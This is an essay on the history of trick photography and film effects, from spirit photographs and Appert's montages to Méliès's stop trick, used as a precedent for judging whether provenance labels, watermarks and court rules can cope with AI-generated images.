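# Trick Photography, from Méliès to Digital Compositing, as a Precedent for Labelling AI-Generated Images

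## What it means for a picture to be authentic

Trick photography is the making of photographs and films that seem to record something that never happened in front of a camera. It is nearly as old as photography. In the 1860s the American photographer William Mumler passed off multiple exposures as portraits of ghosts. Around 1900 the French stage magician Georges Méliès built a successful business on films in which people vanished, multiplied or turned into something else. Studios later combined separately made images into single shots, first on film and then on computers, and by 2023 anyone could use software to generate a photorealistic picture from a typed description. People have used photographs and films as evidence throughout this history. Technology companies and legislators now want pictures to carry signals of their origin, such as a signature in the file, a pattern hidden in the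 image or a visible notice. The history of trick photography shows how people behave around convincing fakes, so it may offer hints about whether such signals will work.

A short clip of police charging a crowd may be an unaltered camera recording, a recording that someone has partly changed, or footage generated entirely by an AI model. Altered and generated pictures are both in circulation. The Decoder reported in 2026, in *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, that the White House had shared a doctored image of a protester and that Russian influence operations were spreading AI-generated videos to discourage Ukrainians from enlisting. The Microsoft study behind that article, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), sorts media into camera-captured, AI-modified and AI-generated, and examines the technical means of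 telling them apart.

### Why a photograph counted for more than a drawing

When the railway magnate Leland Stanford wanted to know whether a galloping horse ever has all its hooves off the ground, he turned to the photographer Eadweard Muybridge. Cavedon-Taylor (2021), in *Arrangement and Timing*, explains why it was rational to choose a photographer over a sketch artist. An artist would have drawn the legs where he believed them to be, and Stanford wanted to check such beliefs. On the causal theory of photography, a photograph takes its content from the scene, while a drawing takes its content from what the maker thinks about the scene. A painter who hallucinates therefore paints the hallucination, while a photographer who hallucinates still gets a picture of what was there. The theory also explains why a stranger or dog the photographer never noticed can photobomb a photograph, and why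 nothing equivalent happens in painting.

The philosopher Kendall Walton gave the idea its best-known form in 1984, and *On The Epistemic Value of Photographs* separates two strands in his argument. The first is that a photograph depends on the scene it shows. If the ancestor in a family portrait had smiled instead of frowning, the portrait would show a smile. A careful painter's work can depend on the scene in the same way. The second strand is that this dependence involves the painter's mind in a painting but nobody's mind in a photograph.

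The philosopher Catharine Abell points out exceptions in both directions. Someone drawing a mountain may follow its features faithfully or fall back on a stock formula, and a photographer can cut the link to the scene by painting over the picture. *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (Habgood-Coote, 2023) attributes the reliability of photographs more to professions that punish manipulation than to optics. Still, the causal account describes something viewers have relied on, and AI images challenge it in an odd way.

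Magnus (2023), in *Generative AI and photographic transparency*, asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for Abraham Lincoln in a funny hat and got a recognisable Lincoln with something like a pom-pom on his head. The picture partly passes Walton's test. Magnus's beliefs about Lincoln's face played no part in it, and if Lincoln had lost his nose as a boy, the nose in the picture would probably look different too, because the software learned from photographs of him. Magnus distinguishes generated pictures from photographs by the kinds of mistake each process makes. When given the misspelled name "Ehbruham Lynkon", the software returned a man who looked little like Lincoln, an error that no camera could make. For evidence, a simpler difference matters more. A photograph is a trace of a particular event, while a generated picture is not, however good the likeness. This one depends on what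 Lincoln looked like in general, not on any occasion when he wore such a hat.

### Recorded, unaltered and true

Someone who asks whether a picture is real may want to know whether a camera recorded it, whether anyone has changed it since, or whether it shows what the caption describes. The answers to these questions can easily differ. Habgood-Coote recounts that many nineteenth-century photographers could not expose land and sky properly in one shot, so they printed the sky from a separate negative and sometimes used the same sky in several pictures. Cameras had recorded both parts of these pictures and someone had altered the result, but a caption naming the place would still have been true.

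The opposite case, an unaltered picture that misleads, is more troublesome. During the Spanish-American War of 1898, film-makers staged cavalry charges and presented them as war footage. Each frame showed real horses and riders and needed no retouching, but a viewer who took it for a scene from the war was wrong. Examining the film more closely would not have helped, because the scene was staged before the shutter opened. Cavedon-Taylor explains that pressing the shutter triggers the photograph, but the state of the scene gives it its structure, and anyone can rearrange the scene first. The frame would mislead nobody if it were captioned "re-enactment", so the falsehood lies in the words that go with it. Framing can mislead even without words. Habgood-Coote gives the example of a group photograph that leaves one person out of the frame, so viewers may conclude that the person was not there.

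Even the line between recorded and altered pictures is not sharp. Habgood-Coote defines a deepfake as the product of a recording technology and a deep learning system together, and accepts that this includes a photograph from a camera whose autofocus uses deep learning. Almost nobody would call that picture a fake. A change matters to a viewer when it affects what the picture seems to show.

Provenance is the record of where a picture came from and what people and software have done to it. It can help establish how a picture was recorded and altered, but not whether its caption is true. The most prominent attempt to supply such a record comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose technical standard, also called C2PA, attaches a cryptographically signed history, known as Content Credentials, to a file. The group's explainer gives the example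 of Bob, who receives a video full of alarming allegations from his friend Alice. With the right application, Bob can establish which organisation published the video and that nobody has modified it since the credential was attached. He still has to judge the allegations for himself, and C2PA acknowledges that provenance alone cannot show whether content is true. The credential also may not reliably describe what happened before it was attached. Young and colleagues note that a signer can add credentials to existing media retroactively, and that the signer's assertions about its origin and history are only as reliable as the signer.

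The word "authentic" tends to hide the difference between a picture whose record is intact and one that is truthful. In the C2PA glossary, authenticity is a matter of facts that software can verify have not been tampered with. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis very critical of the standard, uses the word for properties such as whether the content truthfully represents real events. A signed, unaltered frame of a staged cavalry charge would be authentic in the first sense but not in the second. An authenticity signal, more modestly, is anything attached to a picture or hidden in it to show people or machines where the picture came from.

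### Which film tricks resemble a deceptive AI image

Film tricks alter the picture, but most of them mislead nobody. In a 1972 essay known in English as "Trucage and the Film", the French film theorist Christian Metz sorted them by what the audience perceives, a scheme Kessler (2015) explains in *Méliès / Metz*. Imperceptible tricks are those that viewers do not notice, such as a stunt performer standing in for an actor or a device that evens out the heights of two stars. Invisible tricks, a slightly confusing term, are those that viewers sense but cannot locate. People watching *The Invisible Man* (1933) knew the film used effects and admired it for them, but could not say how the effects worked or exactly where they were. Visible tricks, such as slow motion, are plain to see.

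Metz called this arrangement *machination avouée*, an admitted deception. A trick that nobody suspects is in a sense wasted, since the audience is supposed to marvel at it. Kessler places the stop trick, the splice Méliès used to make people vanish, among the tricks that viewers sense but do not locate, and insists that it was not an attempt at fraud. Méliès's audience knew it was watching conjuring. Stage magicians of the period campaigned against spiritualists and quacks, and Méliès mocked such people in several films.

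A generated clip meant to pass as news needs viewers who suspect nothing, so unnoticed tricks are a much closer precedent than slow motion or the effects in *The Invisible Man*. *The Defilement Into the Look* (1977), which paraphrases Metz, describes effects so completely invisible "that the spectator is truly deceived". In *True lies*, Prince (1996) gives digital examples. Technicians hid the wires that held up stunt performers in *Cliffhanger* and erased a Harrier jet that had accidentally appeared in shots from the film *True Lies*.

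Whether viewers notice a trick often depends more on its subject than on the technique. *A Peircean Lens on Cinematic Special Effects* (Lefebvre, 2021) compares paintings that film-makers combined with live action. The painted interiors of Hindley Hall, in Alfred Hitchcock's *The Paradine Case* (1947), look like those of many English country houses, so an unsuspecting viewer takes them for a photographic record of a real house. The Death Star in *Star Wars* may be just as well painted, but everybody knows it doesn't exist. Similarly, many people missed the digital replacement of an actor's face in *The Social Network*, while in *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* the result was so strange that it was plainly an effect.

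Lefebvre's remaining example, the painted White House in the comedy *Dave* (1993), is perhaps the closest to a deceptive AI image of a public figure, because it points to a real and familiar thing and passes for a trace of it without being one. But the audience of *Dave* had come for a story, whereas a deceptive AI image is presented as a record of events.

Metz observed that even unnoticed tricks usually come out afterwards, in reviews, interviews and reports from the set, and Kessler adds "making-of" films on DVDs. Studios benefit from this because audiences admire the skill, but someone passing off a generated clip as news has every reason to keep quiet. An "AI-generated" label is meant to turn an unnoticed trick into an admitted one, and it has to do so without the cooperation of the people whose clips most need it.

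### Bypassed and ignored

Besides signed records, the signals now in use include watermarks, which are patterns hidden in the picture that a matching detector can find, and labels, which are notices the viewer can see. Two separate predictions to test are that people will bypass these signals and that people will ignore them.

"Bypassed" means that someone removes the signal, forges it, or never applies it. Removal need not be malicious, since a screenshot copies what is on the screen but not the attached record. Losing the record this way, or by uploading or re-encoding the file, is called stripping. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a forgery in which Adam Horshack used a Nikon Z6 III camera to sign an AI image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but one of Adobe's checking tools still reported the signature as valid months later. Never applying the signal is the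 easiest route, because the C2PA standard is optional and a forger can choose software that adds nothing.

For this prediction to fail, a signal would have to stay with the picture, or be recoverable from it, through ordinary sharing and editing and through deliberate attack. Checking tools would have to catch forgeries. Enough cameras and generators would also have to apply the signal for its absence to mean something, which is some way off. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials begins with "Maybe." Survival will be a matter of degree. A watermark that withstands casual copying but not an expert's attack would be useful against careless reposting but of little use against a state's propaganda service.

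"Ignored" means that the signal is present but viewers do not notice it in ordinary use, misunderstand what it covers, or do not adjust their beliefs to match. Getting viewers to understand the signal may be the hardest part. Young and colleagues found general confusion about the purpose and limits of these methods. A viewer who takes a valid signature as proof that the caption is true has noticed the signal and acted on it, but is worse off as a result. Tests on files can show whether a signal is easy to bypass, but finding out whether people ignore it takes experiments with people.

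A watermark might withstand every attack but never be shown to viewers, while a large printed label is hard to overlook but easy to crop out. A label that did win the public's attention would also become more worth faking. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which alter the signals so that authentic content looks synthetic or synthetic content looks authentic. Such an attack works only where viewers heed the signals, so nobody has much reason to forge a mark that everyone ignores.

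## Spirit photographs and composite prints, 1860s to 1890s

### Skies from a second negative

Photographers first combined negatives to fix blank skies. The coating on a mid-nineteenth-century glass plate reacted strongly to blue light and hardly at all to green or red. A landscape therefore needed a long exposure to bring out the grass and trees, which overexposed the sky and left it blank. One photographer quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future* called such skies "ghastly, lifeless". A much shorter exposure kept the clouds but left the land nearly black.

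Photographers solved the problem with combination printing, which joined two negatives in one print. The photographer exposed one plate for the land and another, more briefly, for the sky, not necessarily in the same place or on the same day. He pressed the land negative against a sheet of light-sensitive paper, covered the sky area with a mask cut along the horizon to keep it white, and left the sheet in daylight until the land had printed. He then swapped in the sky negative, covered the printed land, and exposed the sheet again. The join was invisible if the mask had a slightly soft edge or followed a line of hills.

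The French photographer Gustave Le Gray made seascapes with separately photographed clouds. In 1857 George Washington Wilson used a cruder method, cutting figures out of individual portraits of society people, pasting them together into a crowd and photographing the collage. According to Smithsonian magazine, his gallerist had "numerous inquiries" about when and where these people had met. Wilson's group is an early case of viewers mistaking a composite for a record of an event, and it seems to have caused more curiosity than alarm.

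Some photographers objected to altered pictures. Habgood-Coote describes exhibitions in the 1850s that showed retouched photographs, sometimes beside the originals, and photographic societies in London and Paris that tried to exclude retouched work from their exhibitions. Displaying the original beside the retouched version is about as informative as a label can be, but only visitors to the exhibition saw the comparison, and prints sold in shops carried no such notice.

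### Two exposures on one plate

Multiple exposure puts one image on top of another. A photographic plate adds up all the light that reaches it, whenever it arrives. Dark parts of a scene leave the plate almost untouched, so a second image can register there.

A photographer could make a ghost by briefly photographing an assistant in white drapery against a black cloth, then using the same plate to photograph a customer with a full exposure. The assistant came out faint because the first exposure was short. The wall and furniture behind the customer showed through the figure because their light fell on the same part of the plate. Film-makers later used the same principle to put several copies of an actor in one shot.

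A ghost could also appear by accident. Photographers reused glass plates, and if they cleaned one badly, the previous sitter might show faintly behind the next. William Mumler, a Boston engraver and amateur chemist, probably made his first "spirit" photograph this way when he took a self-portrait in the early 1860s. National Geographic's *Why the U.S. was so obsessed with 'ghost photos'* identifies the woman who appeared beside him as probably Hannah Frances Green, a photographer and spirit medium who worked nearby and later married him.

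### The case against William Mumler

Mumler turned the accident into a business. The Civil War had left many Americans bereaved, and spiritualists held that the dead could communicate with the living. According to the Photographic Resource Center's *Spiritualism and Spirit Photography*, he charged as much as $10 for a portrait and guaranteed results. Many sitters recognised a dead relative in the pale figure behind them.

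In 1868 Mumler moved to Broadway in New York. More than 200 portrait photographers worked there, the historian Peter Manseau explains in BackStory's *Segment from Haunted Histories*, but only Mumler offered spirit photographs. The mayor, A. Oakley Hall, was then campaigning against small-time swindlers. After a newspaper reporter complained at City Hall in 1869, the city marshal charged Mumler with fraud.

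The prosecution tried to show that any competent photographer could do what Mumler did. One of its witnesses, the showman P. T. Barnum, had posed for the New York photographer Abraham Bogardus, and the resulting picture showed the ghost of Abraham Lincoln hovering over him (Rorotoko, 2009). The prosecution also described several ways to produce a ghost. A photographer could put a glass plate that already had a faint figure on it in the holder, in front of the fresh one, or have an assistant in white step behind the sitter for part of the exposure. He could also leave an old image on a badly cleaned plate, or add the ghost from a second negative when making the print.

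All of these methods work, but they showed only that spirit photographs could be faked, not which trick, if any, Mumler had used on a particular customer. Sceptical photographers had gone into the darkroom with him and failed to catch him using one. The magistrate had only to decide whether to send the case to a grand jury, and he let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved "trick and deception". A few days later *Harper's Weekly* remarked that if there was a trick, it had "certainly not been detected as yet". Stony Brook University's *What Spirit Photography can tell us about the Science behind Spiritualism* quotes this line but presents the pictures as definite fakes. On several occasions people caught Mumler reusing old negatives and passing off the living as the dead.

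The hearing damaged Mumler's reputation, and he destroyed most of his negatives, but he did not stop entirely. His best-known picture, taken a few years later, shows Mary Todd Lincoln with her murdered husband's translucent figure behind her. Nobody knows whether she believed it was real. Manseau, in Smithsonian magazine, thinks many people took spirit photographs "seriously, but not literally", and that the comfort was enough. If so, telling those customers how the trick worked might not have changed much.

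### What the New York World feared

After the hearing, the *New York World* published a column that reads like a recent article about deepfakes. The columnist, as quoted by Habgood-Coote, wrote that people had treasured photographs in the belief that, "like figures, they could not lie", but that photographs had now been shown to lie very exactly. The columnist imagined the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's embrace, and worried about private reputations and about the "historian of future times".

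This was mostly wrong about how people would treat photographs. Families kept buying portraits, newspapers printed photographs in quantity once the half-tone process made that possible, and American courts used photographs more in the 1880s than they had before. The public also seems to have become harder to fool with this trick. When Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, championed spirit photographs and a set of fairy pictures in the early 1920s, one headline called him "Hopelessly Crazy".

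Continued use of photographs is weaker evidence of trust than it looks, though. Nobody asked newspaper readers in 1870 how much they trusted photographs, and people may rely on a source they half distrust if they have nothing better. Manseau also doubts that the public then expected photographs to be objective, so there may have been less trust to lose than the *World* supposed. Where photographs did become dependable, they did so largely because somebody took responsibility for them. Newspapers developed professional rules against faking, and courts required a witness.

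### Appert's pictures of the Paris Commune

The *World*'s worry about future historians came true at least once. In the spring of 1871 a revolutionary government, the Commune, held Paris for about two months before the French army crushed it. The portrait photographer Eugène Appert then issued a series, *Crimes de la Commune*, which showed the Commune's supporters imprisoning women and priests and shooting captives.

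Appert photographed none of these events as they happened. He took pictures of the streets and buildings where they had occurred, and separately photographed actors in the poses he wanted. He then replaced the actors' heads with those of real communards. Cardiff University's *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a short essay by Habgood-Coote, adds that some of the heads came from Appert's stock of studio portraits and others from pictures he had taken in prison. Appert pasted everything together and painted in smoke, blood and shadows. Face-swapped deepfakes are made in much the same way.

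The captions helped make the scenes look like records. They listed the people pictured and gave dates. The caption for the killing of the Dominican friars of Arcueil also gave the street number and the time, half past four. The friars and other hostages of the Commune really had died, so a caption's main claim could be true even though the picture above it was invented.

The pictures sold widely as prints and postcards and inflamed opinion, but their sales do not show that buyers thought they were photographs of the actual killings. Some may have seen them as illustrations, like the engravings in the weekly papers. In the Cardiff essay, Habgood-Coote writes that the series seems to have convinced much of the French public. In a longer article published two months later, he says it is unclear whether people thought the pictures were genuine, though he expects that a public with little knowledge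 of photographic tricks took them seriously. The evidence supports only this more cautious claim. The strongest evidence that anyone believed the pictures comes from the 1930s, when a historian took the montages for real photographs of staged events.

### A witness for the photograph

American courts used photographs without settling how far to trust cameras. They required someone who knew the scene to testify that the picture represented it accurately. As the legal scholar Jennifer Mnookin explains on the University of Virginia's *Photographic Evidence* page, this could be the photographer or anyone else familiar with what the picture showed. The witness testified under oath and could be cross-examined. Mnookin's article *The Image of Truth* (1998) traces how judges came to treat photographs by analogy with maps and diagrams, as illustrations of a witness's testimony.

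Some judges thought a photograph was worth more than that. In 1882, thirteen years after Mumler went free and the *World* announced that photographs could lie, the Supreme Court of Georgia approved the use of a photograph of a murder victim's slashed throat in *Franklin v. State*. The man had been buried by then, so the jury could not inspect the wound. In an opinion quoted in the University of Virginia's *Photographs furnish evidence*, Chief Justice James Jackson wrote that the court could not imagine "a more impartial and truthful witness than the sun". He expected the picture to be more accurate than anyone's memory.

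Requiring a witness gave some protection against composites. A lawyer offering an Appert montage would have had to find someone willing to swear that the shooting looked like that, and a witness who lied could be identified and punished for perjury. But if nobody had seen the event, there was no one to vouch for the picture.

Automatic cameras made that limit impractical, and during the twentieth century courts relaxed it through the "silent witness" rule, which allows a photograph to prove something no human saw if there is evidence that the process behind it was reliable. In *United States v. Taylor* (1976), a bank camera started only after robbers had locked the staff in the vault. Witnesses who had not been there explained how the camera worked and how the film was removed, developed and kept, and the appeals court accepted the prints. C2PA is now meant to carry much of this kind of provenance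 information in the file itself.

### Courts and AI-generated evidence

The general federal standard for authenticating evidence, Rule 901(a), is low. The party offering a video needs only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find that it is what the party claims, and one knowledgeable witness is usually sufficient. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) summarises an argument that this approach depends on an unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine from synthetic media, or at least recognise when they cannot.

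A committee of the federal judiciary has drafted but not adopted Rule 901(c), an addition covering deepfakes. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, by the committee's chair (Furman, 2026), describes a two-step procedure. A party who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item must first present enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. If that party succeeds, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic.

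Under the first step, a general claim that anyone can fake a video would not be enough, just as Barnum's portrait with Lincoln's ghost was not enough to convict Mumler in 1869. The draft does not directly address the liar's dividend, the benefit a person gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. The committee's note leaves that problem to existing rules. It cites a 2019 case in which an appeals court upheld the exclusion of a courtroom demonstration of how easily someone can fake a text message, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in the case. Canadian judges have similar guidance under existing law. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of an Ontario court that accepted that deepfakes exist but rejected unsupported claims that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

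The second step departs from the nineteenth-century rule. Once there is real evidence of fabrication, testimony from a witness with knowledge would ordinarily no longer be enough, because such a witness may sincerely mistake a deepfake for the real thing. The committee justifies the higher bar partly on the grounds that anyone can now make a deepfake with little effort. Buccafusco (2004) points out in *Gaining/Losing Perspective on the Law, or Keeping Visual Evidence in Perspective* that the tools of early photography stayed beyond the public's reach for many years.

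The challenger's evidence would often come from the history of the file. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) lists eight warning signs that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed adding to the note. At most two concern what a person can see or hear in the recording. The others include missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. Missing metadata should count for little by itself, because metadata is stripped from genuine pictures too.

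The committee held back mainly because it found so few cases. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who responded to a survey had faced a deepfake challenge. That figure leaves out any fakes that nobody questioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant's fabricated recordings led to a federal indictment. The government later had the indictment dismissed, with no explanation on the docket. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, and the committee learned of the case only because a judge mentioned it in the survey.

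At the committee's October 2026 meeting, OpenAI's policy counsel Shira Anderson said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI images. The following month, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI evidence project. A knowledgeable witness is still usually enough to get a video before a federal jury.

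## Méliès, the stop trick and multiple exposure, 1895 to 1910

William Mumler never admitted that the ghosts in his photographs were a trick. The magicians who took up film in the 1890s also used multiple exposure, along with the new stop trick, but they performed for people who had paid to see tricks. A viewer might not believe that a woman had really vanished, even with no idea how the trick was done. It is harder to establish how common this reaction was than many histories of cinema suggest.

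### The stop trick, frame by frame

The new method was the stop trick. The film-maker changes something in the scene between two shots with identical framing, then joins the shots so that they look like one. This works because a film is a series of still pictures, roughly sixteen a second in the 1890s, and viewers cannot tell from the screen how much time passed between one picture and the next.

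The operator fixes the camera in place, since even a small shift would make the background jump. The actors perform up to the moment of the change, then hold their poses while the operator stops cranking and an assistant swaps one object or person for another. The operator then starts cranking again and the actors carry on.

At this stage the trick still looks clumsy. A hand-cranked camera cannot stop dead, and as it slows down each frame gets more light, so the last few come out too pale. So do the first few when it starts up again. The actors may also have swayed or lowered an arm. If frame 200 is the last good one with a woman in the chair, the camera might take the next five frames to stop and another five to get back up to speed. Somebody then has to cut out frames 201 to 210 and glue frame 200 to frame 211, or to a slightly later frame where the actors' positions fit better. On the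 screen, the woman disappears from one frame to the next, in a sixteenth of a second.

The Edison company used a substitution of this kind in *The Execution of Mary Stuart* (1895), a film by Alfred Clark that lasts less than half a minute. Mary kneels and lays her head on the block. The crew then stopped the camera, replaced the performer with a dummy, and resumed filming before the axe fell. However convincing the blow looked, anyone who knew that Mary died in 1587 knew that the film did not show her real execution.

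Georges Méliès had owned the Théâtre Robert-Houdin, a magic theatre in Paris, since 1888. In 1896 he filmed a version of a famous stage illusion, the vanishing lady. In the film, he covers his assistant, Jeanne d'Alcy, with a cloth, whips the cloth away to show an empty chair, conjures up a skeleton in her place, covers that and brings her back. Moviegoings' *Film History Essentials* compares how well the film's three substitutions work. The first is the easiest to spot, because the edges of d'Alcy's dress are showing when she disappears. The skeleton's arrival is the cleanest, with almost no shift elsewhere in the picture. For her return, Méliès placed the join just as he starts to spread the cloth over the skeleton, when few people would be looking for it.

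The staging of the film suggests that Méliès expected viewers to look for an explanation of the trick. In the theatre, the seat of the chair dropped forward and the lady escaped through a flap in a fake rubber newspaper and a trapdoor beneath it, while a wire frame held up the cloth after she had gone. Méliès rules out this known explanation in the film by unfolding and flapping a real newspaper, showing off an ordinary chair and using a cloth so thin that d'Alcy's figure is visible through it.

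### The hidden splice

For many years historians called this technique "stop-motion" (a term now more familiar from puppet animation) and thought that it more or less consisted of stopping the camera. Méliès encouraged this belief. The film historian Tom Gunning, in *Lunar Illuminations*, compares him to a chef who explains a recipe but keeps the last ingredient secret. Méliès talked about stopping the camera but not about cutting and gluing the film. His 1907 essay on film-making leaves out both steps, probably because he wanted to protect his methods, according to Artefake's *Artificially arranged scenes* (1990).

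Jacques Malthête, a film historian and great-grandson of Méliès, found the splices in Méliès's films by examining original prints. In the vanishing-lady film they are visible in the top third of the picture. André Gaudreault, another film historian, found that what looks like a single shot in a Méliès film may contain more than a dozen splices, and that many other early film-makers worked in the same way. According to Artefake, Méliès had to cut the film for every substitution because of the camera's inertia.

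These findings also changed the reputation of Méliès's fixed camera. The French historian Georges Sadoul had said the films showed the view of "the gentleman in the stalls", with the actors always visible from head to toe, and took this as a sign that Méliès was still thinking in terms of theatre. Kessler (2012), in *The Gentleman in the Stalls*, follows Gunning in treating the fixed view as part of the trick, since it keeps viewers from noticing the join. Scholars still dispute whether to call the technique editing. Malthête prefers "collage" because, as Kessler explains elsewhere, these cuts serve a completely different purpose from later narrative cuts.

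The splice also matters for the question of evidence. Every frame of the vanishing-lady film is an unretouched photograph of something that was in front of the camera, first a woman in a chair and later a skeleton. Only the join is false, so someone would have to examine the strip, rather than each frame separately, to find the cut. The joins were on screen at every showing, yet historians paid them little attention until around 1980.

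### The bus and the hearse

Méliès claimed that he discovered the stop trick by accident. He was filming traffic on the Place de l'Opéra in Paris when the camera jammed, and he needed about a minute to restart it. When he projected the film, he saw an omnibus turn into a hearse and men turn into women. By his account, he was filming disappearances on purpose two days later.

Gunning doubts this story because such stories are rarely true, Méliès knew that journalists loved them, and a professional magician hardly needed an accident to think of hiding the crucial part of a trick. The Edison film had also used the method a year earlier. According to Moviegoings, Méliès quite possibly saw that film and worked out how it was done, though the site prefers the legend.

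The story can't be checked against the footage because, according to The Cine-Tourist's *la Place de l'Opéra, 1896-1929*, Méliès's catalogue lists three films of the square and all of them are lost. The dates don't rule the story out, since Thierry Lefebvre (2005), in *Le Paris de Georges Méliès*, lists two of the films among the Paris views from mid-1896 to mid-1897. Méliès says he repaired the film where it had broken before projecting it, so even his own version includes a splice at the point where the bus becomes a hearse.

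### Seven exposures on one strip

Multiple exposure was already familiar from still photography by the time Méliès used it. The operator filmed one performance, covered the lens, wound the strip back to the starting point and filmed another performance over the first. Because film recorded movement, the two performances also had to be timed to match, so that a ghost appeared in the right place in every frame.

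A typical camera of the period exposed eight frames for each turn of the crank, so operators counted the turns to find the same frame again after rewinding. The performer also had to count, because the film of the earlier performance had not been developed and nobody could look at it.

A figure added over a lit wall came out transparent, as in spirit photographs, so a film-maker who wanted a solid figure had to keep the background behind it black. In *A Trip to the Moon* (1902), the dark sky in the story served as that background. A comet, added by a second exposure, crosses it while the explorers sleep on the lunar surface below.

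Méliès had already taken the method much further in *L'Homme orchestre* (The One-Man Band, 1900), in which he plays all seven members of a band. He sits on the first of seven chairs, and a second Méliès gets out of him and moves to the next chair. A third emerges from the second, and so on until there are seven musicians, who then play together on different instruments.

To appear as seven musicians at once, Méliès had to expose the same strip of film seven times. He played one musician on each pass, while the areas meant for the others stayed dark. When a new musician split off from the previous one, Méliès had to start the exposure sitting in exactly the same place and pose as the previous musician at that frame. During the concert, each musician had to stay within his own area, because wherever two overlapped, one would show through the other. If Méliès came in half a second late on one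 pass, that musician would be eight frames behind the rest of the band. All seven performances were on the same negative, so a mistake in the last could ruin the previous six.

Very few people in the audience could have explained the rewinding and frame counting, but they didn't need to understand the technique to know that one man cannot be seven people.

### Films sold as magic

Méliès and the exhibitors also presented these films as magic and spectacle. The French title of the vanishing-lady film, *Escamotage d'une dame chez Robert-Houdin*, includes the name of his magic theatre. In London, magicians showed films as part of the programme at the Egyptian Hall. *A Trip to the Moon* had its first success in fairground booths, among other attractions that promised to amaze. The American catalogue of Méliès's company, Star Film, used the heading "artificially arranged scenes", which, according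 to Artefake, probably covered his staged stories and his transformation films. The heading was an early label for fabricated pictures, but it was addressed to the exhibitors who bought the prints, so the audience had to rely on the venue, the showman and the film itself.

Méliès usually made the trickery clear enough in the film itself. In *Les Cartes vivantes* (The Living Playing Cards, 1904), he plays a magician who holds up a card, cups a hand to his ear as if someone in the audience had complained that it was too small, steps forward, and enlarges it until everyone can see the nine of spades. Kessler argues that this pretended exchange works because viewers know they are looking at a man on a screen. They imagine a stage, and the difference between the stage and the screen is part of the fun.

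Méliès was open about using tricks but secretive about how they worked. He wrote in 1926 that a stage conjuror works in front of an audience that misses nothing, whereas a film-maker can prepare everything undisturbed and out of sight, and so can create much more marvellous effects.

### The audience that fled from a train

The best-known story about early film audiences, however, suggests that they mistook film for reality. The Lumière brothers show a film of a train pulling into a station, and the spectators, thinking it is about to run them over, scream and run for the door. Writers have repeated the story so often that, as the historian Stephen Bottomore observes in an article quoted in Film Studies For Free's *en train de cinema railways and movies* (2012), it has become known as "the founding myth of cinema". If it were true, it would be hard to argue that the same public enjoyed Méliès's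 films knowing they were tricks.

In *Lumière's Arrival of the Train*, Loiperdinger (2004) found no evidence of the panic in the files of the Paris police, the press reports or the Lumières' published letters. The screenings took place in a basement room with 180 seats, standing room for another 30 or 40 people, and a steep staircase to the street, where the next audience was already pushing to get in. A missing record proves little by itself, but a stampede there would almost certainly have injured someone, and one would expect a record of that. Movies Silently's *The Countryman and the Cinematograph (1901) A Silent Film Review* (2022) adds that film news in the 1890s very commonly described audiences' reactions.

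The picture was not much like a real train, either. It was about nine feet wide, black and white, silent and flickering, and the projector rattled right behind the audience. The dates in the legend are also wrong. The Lumières' first commercial show, on 28 December 1895, did not include a film of an arriving train. A newspaper first mentioned one in late January 1896, and Louis Lumière shot the version best known today in the summer of 1897.

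Loiperdinger traces the story to reviews that tried to describe a new sensation. Félix Regnault wrote in *L'Illustration* that the locomotive grew immense, "as if it were going to crush the audience". The legend treats this comparison as fact. The young Maxim Gorky imagined the train smashing the hall and everyone in it, but immediately called it "a train of shadows". Showmen also encouraged the story. One New York exhibitor stationed paramedics with a stretcher at the entrance as a publicity stunt.

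By 1901 film-makers were making fun of the story that audiences fled from a filmed train. In a comedy by the British film-maker Robert Paul, a countryman runs away from a train on screen, and Edwin Porter copied the idea in the United States the following year. These films would have failed as comedies if their own audiences had been inclined to run away.

Gustav Schönwald, who worked as a projectionist in Berlin in 1896, did recall that people cried out when a horse reared and fled their seats when the train approached. But he was writing in 1916, after the anecdote had circulated for twenty years, and Loiperdinger treats his account as nostalgia. Loiperdinger seems right to doubt the fleeing, but the crying out is more believable. The train's image swells as it comes closer, so the train seems to speed up while it is actually braking, and viewers who had never seen this before could well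 have flinched. Gunning compares such reactions to screaming on a roller coaster, which people do without thinking that they are about to die.

### Astonished viewers who knew

In a 1989 essay Gunning used the train legend to build a general account of early audiences. He rejected the idea of a naive spectator "whose reaction to the image is one of simple belief and panic". Early shows often began with a still picture, which the projectionist then set in motion. According to *The Imaginary Perceived as Real* (2019), Gunning argued that this visible change startled people more than any belief that the scene was real. Nineteenth-century stage illusion had prepared them for it. Magicians wanted audiences to keep in mind that they were seeing illusions, since an effect is more astonishing when the viewer knows that it can't be happening.

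In *Magic Panic*, Shubert (2025) accepts that many viewers knew they were watching an illusion, but objects that historians have treated the knowing viewer as a plain fact when it was also an ideal. Showmen and science writers had spent decades teaching the public to watch this way. Paul Philidor, who projected ghostly images with a hidden magic lantern, promised his audiences, "I do not wish to deceive you; but I will astonish you." Showmen and writers also flattered the public by contrasting rational Europeans with people who supposedly panicked.

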